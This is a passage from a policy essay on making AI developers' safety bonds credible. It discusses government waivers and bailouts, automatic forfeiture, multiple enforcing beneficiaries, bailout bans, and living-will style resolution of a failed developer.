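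### Importance does not guarantee leniency

The argument for a high b is that the government needs frontier AI. The government wants to stay ahead of China, its agencies use the models, and a large share of the stock market depends on the industry. Officials who believe this will hesitate to take $50 billion from a leading developer for skipping a test.

Anthropic's experience in 2026 suggests the opposite. Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reports that in February the Pentagon threatened both to label the company a supply-chain risk and to force it to cooperate under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government direct private industry. The Center for American Progress pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since the first treats the company as a danger and the second treats it as indispensable. Rozenshtein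 (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, concludes that the law's ambiguities could favor either side and that what the law allows depends on exactly what the government demands. The Pentagon wanted the technology so much that it was prepared to coerce its maker. A week after Trump's "beautiful thing" remark, the Commerce Department's order led Anthropic to withdraw its two best models.

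Hostility of this kind does not restore the deterrence lost when a rescue is likely, because a bond also deters less if a company can lose it despite complying. Suppose a regulator catches 90% of breaches. A company the government favours has a 50% chance of a waiver, so cheating raises its chance of losing the bond from zero to 45%. A company the government dislikes never gets a waiver but has a 40% chance of losing its bond even if it complies, so cheating raises its chance by only 50 percentage points. To outweigh a $13.6 billion gain from cheating, the favoured company's bond must be about $30 billion and the disfavoured company's about $27 billion. Without favour or hostility, about $15 billion would be enough for either company.

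Anthropic seems to expect this second problem. Its prospectus warns that its views on safety could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). We can't infer a single value of b from this record, and b probably differs between companies and changes with each administration.

### Making the loss believable

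The simplest remedy is automatic forfeiture. The trust deed can require the trustee to pay within, say, ten days of an independent panel's finding, without any official's approval. A government that wanted to spare the company would then have to pass a law or go to court, instead of quietly doing nothing. The government would also be less tempted to waive the forfeiture of a bond already held in trust than to waive a fine, because the company has been operating without that money and losing it does not prevent the company from paying its staff.

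Automatic rules leave no room for discretion, so a badly drafted one will sometimes punish a company that did nothing dangerous. The Credit Suisse case shows that the wording matters even when the regulator is determined to act. "Started training before day 90" is a safer trigger than "seriously endangered the public", although it covers far less of the conduct people fear.

The debt is also harder to forgive if several parties can enforce it. A government department that is the only beneficiary can agree to drop the claim. If the deed also names future victims and several independent charities, each with the right to sue the trustee, the company would have to persuade all of them to drop it. Dewatripont and Maskin's small lenders similarly find a second round of financing harder to arrange. The charities would need a clear duty to collect, since some of them might depend on donations from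 AI founders.

These two steps stop waivers but not refunds. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the government waives the forfeit and, if it does not, a 30% chance that it later gives the money back. Together these make b 51%, and a $13.6 billion gain requires a bond of about $31 billion. Ruling out waivers reduces the required bond to about $22 billion, and ruling out refunds too would bring it back to $15 billion.

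Congress could ban bailouts of AI companies by law. The U.S. Senate's *No Bailout for Crypto Act* (2026), a bill that Senator Dick Durbin introduced in March, would do this for companies in the digital asset market. Gil Friedman suggests a narrower rule that would limit the government grants available to any developer whose disaster its rivals had to pay for. The Revolving Door Project's *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026) asks Democrats to reject public money for the industry under any circumstance. But one Congress cannot bind the next. In 2008 the House voted down a $700 billion rescue programme, and Congress approved it days later, about two weeks after the government had first asked for it. A ban would still have some value, because politicians would have to reverse themselves in public to rescue a company, but they would do so in a bad enough crisis.

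#### Saving the models without saving the owners

A government is more likely to let a company's owners take losses if that doesn't endanger anyone else. Large American banks have to write plans for their own failure, known as living wills. Under the usual plan, the parent company fails and its shareholders and bondholders take the losses, while the branches and payment systems stay open. Berndt and her colleagues credit the living-will requirement, among other rules, with lowering the expected chance of a rescue.

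In one possible AI version, when a developer cannot pay, a court appoints an administrator whom the regulator has approved in advance. The administrator keeps the security and safety staff, decides which models are safe enough to leave running, and cancels the old shares, including any that carry control. New investors or the victims' fund then receive shares in the reorganised company. If the developer was close to a safety breakthrough, the same researchers can finish the work under new owners. This addresses most of Gil Friedman's concern without sparing the people who took the risk.

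The plan needs money from the first day. The separate $1 billion trust described earlier could pay for guards and monitoring, but keeping a company like Anthropic fully open would cost far more. Its operating expenses were $17.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its revenue would fall as some customers left. The government could lend the company what its revenue didn't cover and be repaid before other creditors, as lenders to bankrupt companies often are. That would keep the service running while shareholders still lost everything.

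The administrator would find it harder to keep staff than servers. If employees' options and share awards became worthless, rivals could hire the safety team within days. The administrator would have to offer employees shares in the new company, except for anyone who took part in the breach. Founders might still hope that the government would find them too useful to lose. The living will should therefore name their successors, and the regulator should make the company rehearse the handover while it is still healthy.
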